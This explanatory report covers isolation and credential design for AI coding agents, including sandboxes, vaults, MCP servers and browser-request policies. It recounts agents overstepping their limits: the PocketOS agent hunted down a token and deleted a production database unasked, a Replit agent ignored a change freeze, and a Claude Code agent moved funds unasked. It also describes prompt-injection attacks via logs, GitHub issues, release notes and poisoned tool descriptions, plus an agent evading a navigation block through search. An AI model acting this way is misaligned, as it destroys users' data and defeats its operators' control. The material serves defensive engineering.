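The old design made every session wait while the service started a container, copied the project and launched the harness. A user who only had a question about an earlier result waited for a container that Claude never used. Now Claude can start thinking at once, and a session that runs no commands doesn't need a container. The slowest sessions probably improved most because they had been waiting for the slowest containers.

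These figures measure how soon Claude produces its first word, so a 60% improvement doesn't mean that it finishes tasks 60% sooner. A session that runs tests still needs a container, although the service can prepare it while Claude is thinking. A faster first word hardly matters for an agent that works alone for three hours. Anthropic gives only percentages, so it isn't clear whether the typical user saves half a second or ten seconds.

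### Reasons to keep them together

A harness in the same container as the files can edit them directly, and developers don't have to design and maintain a connection between two services. Anthropic says its first version had both advantages. For a small company with one agent, these advantages may outweigh the benefits of separating the harness from the files.

Keeping everything in the sandbox also means that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the harness gets only what is there. Anthropic gave up this protection for Claude Cowork when it moved the harness onto the user's computer.

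The security argument for separating the harness from the sandbox is mostly about credentials, and a company can move those out of the sandbox while leaving the harness inside. Browser Use, which runs millions of web-browsing agents, puts each one in its own microVM on AgentCore. A separate control service holds the credentials and handles the agent's outgoing calls, so an attacker who takes over an agent finds no credentials in the microVM.

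AWS's newer version of AgentCore Runtime shortens the wait in another way. It prepares an agent once, takes a snapshot and starts each new session from it, so the harness can stay in the microVM without loading from scratch every time. However, creating or updating an agent takes several minutes, compared with seconds in the older version.

Separation is harder to replace when one agent needs several execution environments or when commands have to run on another company's network. Anthropic's customers had the second problem early on. To let Claude work with systems on their private networks, they had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

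### Self-hosted sandboxes under a vendor's harness

With a self-hosted sandbox, Anthropic still runs the loop, but Claude's commands run on the customer's machines. Anthropic introduced this option as a public beta. Customers can use their own servers or rent sandboxes from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel.

A bank, for example, could keep its code and databases on its own network and apply its existing firewall rules to the agent. Its security team could record every command with the tools it already uses, which it can't do inside a vendor's container. The bank could also choose a more powerful machine for a large build. It wouldn't have to maintain the harness, which needs regular changes as models improve. Anthropic added a workaround because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as its context window filled up, but found it useless with the next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5.

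Anthropic's promise that files and repositories stay within the customer's boundary covers only the stored copies. Whatever Claude reads still goes to the model and the session log at Anthropic, so a company that isn't allowed to share customer records with Anthropic would also have to keep Claude from reading them.

The customer must also isolate the commands itself. If it runs the sandbox as an ordinary container on a server that holds other data, it may have weaker protection than Anthropic's own service provides. Renting the sandbox from a specialist avoids some of that work, but another company then handles the files.

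Anthropic offers a separate feature, MCP tunnels, for reaching private tools. The customer runs a small gateway that opens an outgoing connection to Anthropic, so the customer doesn't have to accept connections from the internet. Claude can then use an internal ticket system, for example, through an MCP server. The tunnel is independent of the sandbox, so a company can lock down its self-hosted sandbox completely and still give Claude broad access to its databases through the tunnel.

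### The same protections on a company's own Kubernetes cluster

A company can also build all of this itself on a Kubernetes cluster, which is a group of servers that run containers. Podala Narasimha designed a set of protections for agents that help operate such clusters, and assumes from the start that an attacker controls the agent. The design has seven layers:

| Layer | What the company sets up |
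|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent, with short-lived credentials |
| Authorisation | Read-only access by default, and cluster rules that reject dangerous changes |
| Isolation | A new gVisor or Kata sandbox for each session that runs generated code |
| Network | No outgoing traffic except to approved hosts |
| Tools | A gateway that checks every tool call and its details |
| Data and secrets | Keys that stay with the tool servers and never reach the model |
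| Detection | Monitoring of commands and logs, and a quick way to disable the agent |

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker who controls a program on the cluster uses its log to instruct any agent that reads it to free up capacity by reducing the checkout service to zero copies. Doing so would shut down the checkout.

In this design, one agent reads the logs but can't change anything. It passes a summary to a second agent, which plans what to do. If the second agent still follows the instruction, its request has to go through the gateway, which allows some changes to the number of copies but refuses to set it to zero. A gateway that checked only the tool's name would let the request through.

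If the gateway is badly configured, the cluster is supposed to reject the change as a last resort. The paper's sample rule might not do that, because it applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, and the tool servers that carry out the changes have accounts in another section. A company that copied the rule would have to extend it to those accounts. The paper lists inconsistent policies as a remaining risk, and this rule may be an example.

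The gateway holds a legitimate but disruptive request, such as restarting the checkout service, until an engineer approves it. The approval covers only that exact request and expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else. Limits on repeated changes protect against simple mistakes, such as restarting a service over and over when the fault is in a database.

Sandboxing agents and filtering their outgoing traffic takes a company more work on Amazon's Kubernetes service than on Google's or Microsoft's. Google offers a managed gVisor sandbox for agents, and Microsoft offers a managed version of Kata. On Amazon, the company has to install a sandbox and keep it patched. Google and Microsoft can also filter outgoing traffic by host name, which requires extra software or a proxy on Amazon.

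Podala Narasimha didn't test any of this against real attacks or measure how much it slows agents down. The case for the design is based on reasoning about which layer would stop which attack. It seems sound for a company that already has a team running Kubernetes. A company without one could misconfigure any of the seven layers, and would probably be safer using a managed platform with a narrow role.

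### Who is responsible for what

| Arrangement | Runs the loop | Isolates the commands | Decides what the agent may access | Controls the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library on the company's servers | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| AgentCore with microVMs | Company's code or AWS's harness | AWS | Company | Company, using AWS's options |
| AgentCore with runtime instances | Company's code | AWS separates sessions, and the company decides which agents share one | Company | Company |
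| Google's Agent Runtime | Company's code | Google | Company, unless it keeps Google's default account | Company, using Google's options |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Company | Company sets the rules and Anthropic applies them |
| Claude Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Company or its sandbox provider | Company | Company or its sandbox provider |
| Company's own Kubernetes cluster | Company | Company, sometimes with a sandbox managed by the cloud provider | Company | Company |

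Customers can still be responsible for some of the security work on a managed platform. On AgentCore, AWS maintains the microVMs and patches the operating system's kernel, but customers who supply their own container image have to rebuild it whenever the software inside needs a security update. AWS also makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection, even when they use AWS's harness.

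Some protections work only if the customer blocks the ways to bypass them. AgentCore's gateway, for example, can check who may call an agent and screen the requests. But a caller who can contact the agent directly bypasses those checks, so the customer has to configure the agent to refuse any request that doesn't come through the gateway.

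## Credentials and connected services

Many of the things people want an agent to change, such as a database at a hosting company, a mailbox or a trading account, are outside its sandbox. To change them, the agent sends a request with a credential to the service that hosts them. If the credential permits the action, the service carries it out on its own servers.

A network filter that allows a connected service usually can't distinguish a request to delete a database from one to list its tables, and restoring a snapshot of the sandbox won't recover a deleted database. The broad default roles on Amazon's and Google's cloud agent platforms create this risk, and a single key in a text file on a laptop can also create it.

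### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

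The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed a key to do this, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. It then used `curl` to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's API, the interface that programs use, didn't require confirmation. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

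The backups that PocketOS had set up were on the same volume, so they were lost too. The newest copy Crane could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused the action. The agent also quoted a safety rule it had supposedly broken. That rule banned destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and a request to Railway isn't a Git command.

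In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The user had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent evidently still had the access to make them. A better rule might have helped, but it would not have removed that access.

### Whose key it was

The token belonged to PocketOS. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to the company's services. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the customer's machine. Crane and Railway disagree about why a token created for managing web addresses could delete a database.

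Crane says that Railway's tokens all had full rights and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

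Railway's narrower tokens may not have solved the problem, because as Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But Crane's token probably had to work in production, since a company's custom domains usually lead to its production services, and there it could presumably still have deleted the volume. He needed a token that could only change domains. The closest option on Abdelwahab's list is OAuth, a standard for granting an outside app specific permissions, but Railway designed that option for a different purpose.

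A sandbox could have helped by hiding the file with the token or blocking connections to Railway. Neither account says whether Cursor's sandbox was on. But a developer who wants an agent to manage services on Railway has to allow that connection and give the agent a key.

### How PocketOS got its data back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then helped restore it within an hour of stepping in, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery.

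Railway keeps its own off-site backups in case it loses a data centre. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request also removed the database's backups from view. That would explain why Crane thought three months of bookings were gone. It also means the recovery depended on Railway's staff, since PocketOS couldn't see or restore those copies itself.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

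### The Swedish television series

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported a similar accident at the television production company Mastiff. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The season was due to start on 22 November and will now air in 2027.

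The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors can reassemble the series.

The claim that an agent deleted the edit comes from unnamed sources, and the denial is based on an investigation by a company with its own reputation to protect. The loss shouldn't count as an agent incident without better evidence. Both sides agree that the edit is gone. Anyone or anything with permission to delete files on that server could have deleted it, and a working backup would have made it recoverable.

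### Cyera's 188 cases

Cyera, which sells data security products, has tried to count such accidents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They kept the 344 they considered relevant to businesses and concluded that in 188 of those an AI system had caused damage without any attacker.

The records came from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. They acknowledge that dramatic public cases are overrepresented and that quiet failures are probably missing.

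The published numbers are inconsistent. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the article doesn't say so. Its text gives 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm, while its chart gives 69 and 10. An earlier version of the article lists three separate incidents in which looping agents ran up bills of exactly $47,000, so the collection may include the same story more than once.

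The collection also mixes very different things, including complaints by individual GitHub users, robotaxis that stopped in the road, and a Sears chatbot whose customer records were publicly accessible, apparently because of a badly configured database. The earlier version's claim that some data was permanently lost in the PocketOS case contradicts Railway's account.

StackGen, another vendor, which sells software for running IT systems, found far fewer cases. Channel Dive reports that it went through almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems. StackGen covered a shorter period and may have required stronger evidence, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

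Cyera's collection of incidents is more useful for its examples than for its figures, which can't show how often agents cause damage because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely. The steep rise it found after November 2025 doesn't prove that agents became more dangerous, since many more people were using them and writing about them. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another. The agent had access to the trading account for a legitimate reason, so a sandbox around its commands would not have prevented the transfer.

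### Four ways to supply a credential

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put it in the execution environment, as a file or an environment variable. This works with nearly every tool, but any command the agent runs can read and copy the credential. PocketOS's token was available to the agent in this way, though nobody had meant the agent to have it.

A company can instead bind the credential to one resource when it sets up the sandbox. Anthropic does this for Git repositories in Claude Managed Agents. The setup process uses a repository's token to clone it, then attaches the token to the clone's remote, which is its link to the original. Claude can then push and pull changes without handling the token, and Anthropic says that code in the sandbox can't reach it. Other products that do this may be less safe, because Git can store a token in the repository's configuration file,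 where any command can read it.

The third option is a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to the agent's requests, as with Claude Code's network secrets. The agent normally can't copy the key, but it still decides what to request. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a proxy that added it to every request to Railway, the `volumeDelete` request would still have succeeded.

A proxy can also leak access if its key has permission to create more keys, which some services allow. An agent could ask for a new key through the proxy and read it in the response, so the proxy's key shouldn't have that permission.

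The fourth option is to keep the credential in a vault behind a tool. In Managed Agents, Claude calls an MCP tool through a dedicated proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right credential from the vault and contacts the service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential, and the agent can use only the functions that the tool offers. A tool for Crane's original purpose could have had only functions to add and remove domains, so the agent could not have used it to request a deletion.

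| Where the credential is | Can the agent copy it? | Can the agent misuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment | Yes | Yes, for anything the credential permits |
| Bound to a resource at setup | Depends on where the setup process stores it | Yes, on that resource |
| Added by an outside proxy | Normally no | Yes, for anything the credential and the proxy permit |
| In a vault behind a tool | Normally no | Yes, through the functions the tool offers |

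The vault is the safest of these only if the tool is narrow, because a tool that passes on any request the agent writes is no safer than the proxy. Railway recommends that agents use its remote MCP server, which keeps no tokens on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

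### Giving a credential fewer rights

Whichever method a company uses, the agent can misuse whatever the credential allows, so the credential is worth narrowing even when the agent can't copy it. The company can limit it to certain places, such as a single project, and to certain actions, such as changing domains. PocketOS is an example of why both limits matter.

Read-only access is the most useful limit on actions because many tasks only require the agent to look things up. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to the production system. A read-only agent can still leak customer records, though it can't delete them.

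Short-lived credentials reduce the number of working keys an agent might find. Crane's token was still valid in a file long after he had stopped thinking about it. Rashidi describes a research system called PORTICO that goes further and withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is finished. But an expiry date doesn't prevent misuse while the credential is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

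Even with narrow permissions, an agent can also take actions the user didn't want. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often coding agents did things nobody had requested. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what Claude Code was authorised to do, its rate of unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. All of the extra actions were within its permissions. A company can prevent such actions by narrowing access only if the task doesn't need those permissions.

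Giving an agent access to a paid service also lets it spend money. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill through a valid account, so it makes sense to set a spending limit at the service that charges for the calls. If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, a malfunctioning agent could fail to follow it.

### A separate identity for the agent

Railway treated the agent's request like one from a developer's command line or an automated build, because it had only a valid token to identify the sender. If agents had their own identities, a service could apply different rules to them, such as letting an agent create a database but requiring a person to approve any deletion.

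Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more rights than the person it works for. This rule is sensible for a company assistant that answers questions from many employees, since it prevents a junior employee from reading the payroll through the assistant. But an agent often needs far fewer rights than its user. The rule wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the founder's own account could delete everything.

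Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and expects the answer to be a mixture. An agent that acts purely as the user is easier to set up, but one with its own identity is easier to track, restrict and switch off. If the agent has its own identity, its requests to a service must also identify the user it is acting for.

Rashidi's survey describes a proposal to extend OAuth and a related login standard with credentials for agents, so that a service can trace a request to the person who authorised it. Tracing gets harder when agents delegate work to each other. Another paper in the survey shows formally that one unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

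### Delayed deletion and independent backups

If an agent misuses a valid credential, the service can still make the damage reversible. Railway does this by delaying deletion. It marks a volume for removal and deletes the data only after a waiting period, as Abdelwahab explains in an earlier post. Existing scripts don't need to change much, because the request still succeeds. Crane wanted a confirmation step that uses a route the agent can't access, since an agent might otherwise answer the question itself. But requiring confirmation would break automated jobs that have nobody to answer.

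A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might not miss an old archive for weeks. The delay also applies only to deleting the volume, so an agent with the database's password could empty the tables or fill them with invented values without triggering it.

Backups can repair that kind of damage if they are independent of the original. A backup in another building isn't independent if the same credential can delete both it and the original, so the agent should have no access to the account that holds the backups. The company also needs to keep older versions, because a nightly copy of a corrupted database is corrupted too.

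A company should practise restoring its backups. TV4 had a backup that failed when it was needed, and PocketOS's three-month-old copy got its customers working again but left large gaps in the data. A developer whose agent can delete local files also needs an independent copy of them. A backup can't undo emails or payments, so it's better to require approval before the agent sends them.

### Local and remote MCP servers

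Companies often connect agents to services through MCP servers, which hold or use credentials on the agent's behalf. Some of these servers run locally, as programs on the user's computer. Anthropic points out that a company can read a local server's code and pin it to one version so that it doesn't change unexpectedly. But local servers usually run outside the sandbox, so a malicious one could read the user's files and keys.

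A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and can access only what the agent sends it or what the connected account lets it read. However, its operator can change it after the user has approved it. A tool that searched a calendar last week could start copying the entries elsewhere, and nothing on the user's computer would look different.

The operator can also change the tool's description, which the harness puts in the model's prompt. Hiding malicious instructions there is called tool poisoning. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning and 7.2% had ordinary security flaws. The researchers could scan those servers because their code was public, which isn't true of many remote ones. Another study tested seven popular programs that connect to MCP servers and found that most didn't check tool descriptions for malicious instructions.

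Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory. It advises users to treat any others as untrusted and to try them first with fake data. That is good advice, but a trial can't show what the operator will change later. A harness could compare each tool's description with the approved version and ask the user to approve it again if it has changed. This would catch a description poisoned after approval, but not a server that changes its behavior and keeps the same description.

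A user who pins a local server to one version doesn't get security updates automatically. Even if a trustworthy server's code stays the same, the data it fetches can become malicious, as when a GitHub connector fetches a stranger's README.

Neither remote nor local servers are safer in every case. A remote server is a reasonable choice when its operator already holds the data. For example, Railway stores its customers' databases, so using Railway's server doesn't expose them to a new company. For an internal database, a company may prefer a local server that it has inspected, run in a separate container with a read-only login.

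### Logged-in browsers

An agent that controls a logged-in browser can use the accounts in it without finding or copying a key. Unlike a token for a single project, a login usually lets the agent do everything the person can do on the site.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) describes an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. The user asked it to investigate a problem report on GitHub. An attacker had written the report and included instructions for the agent to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's website.

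Such an attack is hard to stop by restricting the agent's mouse and keyboard actions, because a click at the same position on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. When Meng and colleagues forbade an agent to navigate directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that checks the requests an agent's browser sends to websites. Whichever way the agent places an order on Amazon, the browser has to send Amazon a request to place it. ceLLMate intercepts each request and looks it up in an "agent sitemap", which translates the site's requests into actions such as "view cart" or "place order". It then applies a policy that allows the action, blocks it or allows it under a condition.

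Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50. ceLLMate uses a language model to pick the policies the task needs from a list written by the site's developers or another trusted party. The model receives only the user's request and the list, so a malicious web page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the selection. When the agent tries to check out, ceLLMate blocks the order if the total on the page is over $50. The agent could still place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

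With suitable policies, ceLLMate blocked the prompt injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and made tasks take 7.25% to 15% longer. The best models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time. In the remaining cases, the user has to notice the mistake in the confirmation window, so ceLLMate still has some of the weaknesses of approval prompts.

The larger obstacle is that somebody has to write the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries, and developers would have to update it whenever the site changed in a relevant way. They argue that websites have an incentive to do this because it protects their users. That may be true of a bank, but a small shop might never write one. If a sitemap is missing an action, ceLLMate adds no protection against it.

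The ceLLMate extension also assumes that the agent stays inside web pages and can't change the browser's settings or open local files, so an agent with a shell on the same computer could get around it. ceLLMate doesn't track where the data in a request came from. If its policy allows the agent to comment on GitHub, a malicious page could cause the agent to paste private information into a public comment, and ceLLMate wouldn't block it.

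## The same task in five environments

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a package that a web application uses to handle dates. The new version breaks some of the application's tests, so the agent also has to fix them and submit the whole change for review.

The developer's laptop has family photographs in `~/photos`, an SSH key for the company's servers and GitHub, a cloud key with production rights, and a browser logged in to email and a bank. The project folder contains a `.env` file with the password for a paid testing service. Git ignores that file, so it isn't on GitHub.

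The agent needs to edit the code, download one package, run the tests and hand over its changes. It doesn't need the photographs, the keys or the browser.

### The configuration in each environment

The defaults below are those the vendors documented in late 2026.

**Unrestricted on the laptop.** The developer starts Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and no sandbox. Without that flag, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Pro, Max and Team sessions now normally begin in auto mode, where a second model reviews riskier actions, and Enterprise sessions begin in Manual mode, where the developer approves them. With both checks off, the agent does the whole job without stopping and uses the SSH key to push its branch to GitHub.

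**Operating-system sandbox.** The developer runs Claude Code in Manual mode with its sandbox on and lets sandboxed commands run without approval. By default, these commands can read nearly the whole disk but write only to the project and a temporary folder. The developer allows connections only to npm's package registry and stops Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. The agent commits its changes, and the developer pushes them.

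The registry has to be on the list because the job includes a download. Installs in Codex also fail until the user turns on network access, according to course slides from UT Austin.

**Local virtual machine.** The developer uses Docker Sandboxes in clone mode, so the agent works on a private copy inside a microVM and the developer fetches its commits afterwards. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the original folder is still mounted read-only, including files that Git ignores, so the agent can read `.env`. The network policy allows connections to npm's registry and Anthropic's servers. The developer leaves SSH agent forwarding on, which is the default, so programs in the virtual machine can log in with the developer's SSH key but can't copy it.

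Docker Sandboxes can also share a folder of skills between sandboxes. Docker describes that folder as read-only by default in one place and writable by default in another, so the developer turns the sharing off.

**Offline cloud session.** The developer uses Codex cloud with its default network setting and adds no keys. Codex copies the project from GitHub, so `.env` stays on the laptop. The agent can't download anything while it works, so the developer adds the new package to the setup script, which runs with internet access.

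**Managed platform.** The company runs its own agent in a microVM on Amazon's AgentCore, with public internet access. The agent's role can read one storage bucket of test data. A separate service holds the GitHub login, supplies a copy of the project and opens the pull request.

### What the agent can reach

| Environment | Read | Change | Send out | Leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted on the laptop | Everything in the developer's account | The same files, plus production systems and logged-in accounts | Anything, to any address | Altered startup files, scheduled jobs, changes to live systems |
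| Operating-system sandbox | Nearly the whole disk, including both keys | The real project and a temporary folder | Anything it can read, but only through npm's registry | Changed code and a new package in the real project |
| Local virtual machine | The project, including `.env` | The private copy and the virtual machine | The project, through npm's registry or Anthropic's servers | Commits to fetch, and the virtual machine until someone deletes it |
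| Offline cloud session | The copy from GitHub | That copy | Nothing over the network while the agent works | A proposed change, and the saved setup for up to 12 hours |
| Managed platform | The copy, the test data and the role's credentials | The copy, and a branch on GitHub | Anything it can read, to any address | A pull request and logs |

The table covers the commands the agent runs. In all five environments, the model's provider also receives whatever the agent reads. In the operating-system sandbox, the kernel's limits don't apply to Claude's built-in file tools, but in Manual mode they need approval to access files outside the project folder.

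The operating-system sandbox lets the agent read far more than it can change, so the safety of the keys depends almost entirely on the network rule. The virtual machine has a similar network rule, but an attacker who got past it would find much less to steal.

### A deletion aimed at the wrong folder

The application's tests create sample images in a `photos` folder inside the project. The agent means to clean up with `rm -rf ./photos` but types `rm -rf ~/photos`, and `~/photos` holds the family photographs.

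On the unrestricted laptop, the command deletes the photographs. Claude Code keeps one safeguard in this mode. It asks before running an `rm` command that would delete the whole home directory, but not before one that deletes an ordinary folder inside it. Auto mode might have stopped the command, because Anthropic has its reviewer block commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session.

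In the operating-system sandbox, the kernel blocks the deletion because the folder is outside the project. It would allow `rm -rf ./src`, which deletes the application's source code, because the agent needs to edit that code. Git could restore the committed files, but uncommitted edits would be lost.

The virtual machine has no `~/photos` folder, so the command does nothing there. Deleting `./src` would destroy only the private copy, because the developer used clone mode. Docker's *Default security posture* says that without clone mode, `sbx run claude` would have mounted the current folder directly and the agent could have deleted any file in it. A direct mount can also expose files elsewhere on the disk if the project contains hard links to them, because a hard link is a second name for the same file.

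In the cloud session, both mistakes affect only a copy. At worst, the developer has to reject a proposed change that removes the source code.

The managed platform also gives the agent a copy, but a wrong path could point to the company's storage instead of a local folder. If the agent tried to empty the test-data bucket, Amazon would block the attempt because the agent's role has read-only access. If the role also allowed deletion, the same mistake would remove data that other teams use, and destroying the microVM wouldn't bring it back.

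### A hidden instruction to send secrets away

The agent reads the new package's release notes to learn how to repair the tests. Someone has added an instruction to the notes that tells AI assistants to collect any keys they can find and post them to a website. Suppose the model follows it.

On the unrestricted laptop, a single request can send out both keys and the `.env` password. The developer then has to notice the theft and revoke the keys.

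In the operating-system sandbox, the agent can read the same secrets, but the proxy blocks the connection to the attacker's website. An attacker could instead use npm's registry, where programmers publish packages. If the hidden instruction included a login for the attacker's npm account, the agent could publish the keys as a package. As in the Claude Cowork leak, the proxy would see only an approved host name. The developer can prevent this by turning on Anthropic's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting, which would keep commands from reading the keys.

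The virtual machine doesn't contain the cloud key or the browser's files, so the most valuable secret the agent can leak is the `.env` password. The npm route is open here too. The agent can also ask to log in with the SSH key, but the network policy blocks connections to every server that accepts it. If the developer later allowed `github.com`, the agent could push to every repository the developer can change.

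In the cloud session, the agent finds no keys and has no connection. It could still copy private text into the proposed change, which would matter if the project were public. A malicious program in the package would be more likely to do harm than the release notes, because it could run during setup and steal the source code, but it couldn't reach the keys on the laptop.

On the managed platform, the agent can steal the role's temporary credentials in any network mode, according to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If it has open internet access, it can send them to the attacker. Unless another rule prevents it, the attacker could then read the test data until the credentials expire. This may be harmless if the test data is made up, but it's a serious breach if someone filled the bucket by copying the customer database.

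### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough way to compare the environments is to estimate the expected loss from each task:

expected loss = chance of failure × value reachable × share not recoverable

"Value reachable" means the damage a failure could do in that environment, in dollars. The share not recoverable is the part that backups, revoked keys and similar measures wouldn't repair. **All the numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic:**

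| Environment | Chance of failure per task | Value reachable | Share not recoverable | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted on the laptop | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | 50% | $10.00 |
| Operating-system sandbox | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | 25% | $0.50 |
| Local virtual machine | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $0.10 |
| Offline cloud session | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 10% | $0.02 |
| Managed platform | 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 | 20% | $0.60 |

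The chance of failure is the hardest number to estimate, but it doesn't affect the ranking if it's the same in all five environments. With these figures, the cloud session would have to fail 500 times as often as the unrestricted laptop to do as much damage on average. The other two numbers are easier to estimate, because a company can list what an agent can reach and test whether its backups work.

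The formula wrongly treats a rare disaster like a small, steady cost. In this example, $10 per task represents a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently losing $100,000, which could ruin a small company. The formula also combines deletions and leaks, although a backup helps only with deletions. A more careful estimate would calculate the two separately and add the results.

### Fewer prompts and more tasks

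People who get a safer environment tend to use it differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that when every file change and command needs approval, a developer can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's sandbox also reduces approval prompts, which the company presents as a way for Claude to "run more autonomously".

Suppose the developer starts with no sandbox but reads every permission prompt, which halves the chance of failure to 1 in 20,000. Here is what might happen next, again with invented numbers:

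| Way of working | Tasks per week | Expected loss per task | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, no sandbox | 10 | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| Prompts and sandbox | 10 | $0.25 | $2.50 |
| Sandbox, no prompts | 10 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Sandbox, no prompts, more tasks | 60 | $0.50 | $30.00 |

The sandbox by itself cuts the weekly loss by 95%. After the developer drops the prompts and runs six times as many tasks, the reduction is only 40%, and at 100 tasks a week there would be no reduction.

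The sandbox is still a reasonable idea, because each task carries a tenth of the original risk and the developer gets six times as much work done. But a company that has to pay for the accidents should look at the total risk, which can rise even as each task gets safer.

Unattended work can also remove a check that people don't notice they rely on. In an ordinary session, auto mode goes back to asking the user after its reviewer has blocked three actions in a row. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so Claude keeps working after the blocks and may try something else. The chance of failure could then rise by more than the factor of two in the example.

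### How one setting can change the ranking

Suppose the repaired tests need to contact a cloud service, so the developer copies the production key into the cloud session as an environment variable. OpenAI doesn't remove the variable before the agent starts, so the agent can read the key, but it can't use it while the Codex session is offline. The remaining danger is that the agent writes the key into the proposed change.

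The key is much more dangerous in a Claude Code cloud session, where the default allowlist includes Amazon's services. If the production systems are on Amazon's cloud, the agent could start deleting them immediately. Suppose the value it can reach rises to $150,000, 40% of which can't be recovered. With the same chance of failure, the expected loss is $6.00 per task, 12 times the loss in the operating-system sandbox on the laptop. That makes the cloud session the second most dangerous environment in the comparison, even though the agent still can't reach the photographs or the browser.

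A key for a separate test account would avoid most of this. If the job needs a powerful key, the company can at least keep it where the agent's code can't copy it. OpenAI recommends vault credentials for this in its hosted agent service.

Moving a sandbox can change the ranking even if nobody adds a key. When a developer copies a tightly restricted Docker sandbox from a laptop to Docker's cloud, Docker doesn't copy the local network rules, so the developer has to set them up again. According to Docker's *Network policies*, the cloud platform applies a policy called "Open" by default, which allows connections to any host. Selecting the stricter "Balanced" policy alongside it makes no difference, because the platform combines the two lists of allowed hosts.

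On AgentCore, the company might switch from microVMs to shared virtual servers to save time or money. AWS warns that any agent on such a server can read the credentials of every other agent there. An agent with a narrow role could then use the credentials of one that manages production.

### What an organisation can enforce

A company can recommend the safest of these setups, but employees may not use it. The product determines which parts of that setup the company can make mandatory.

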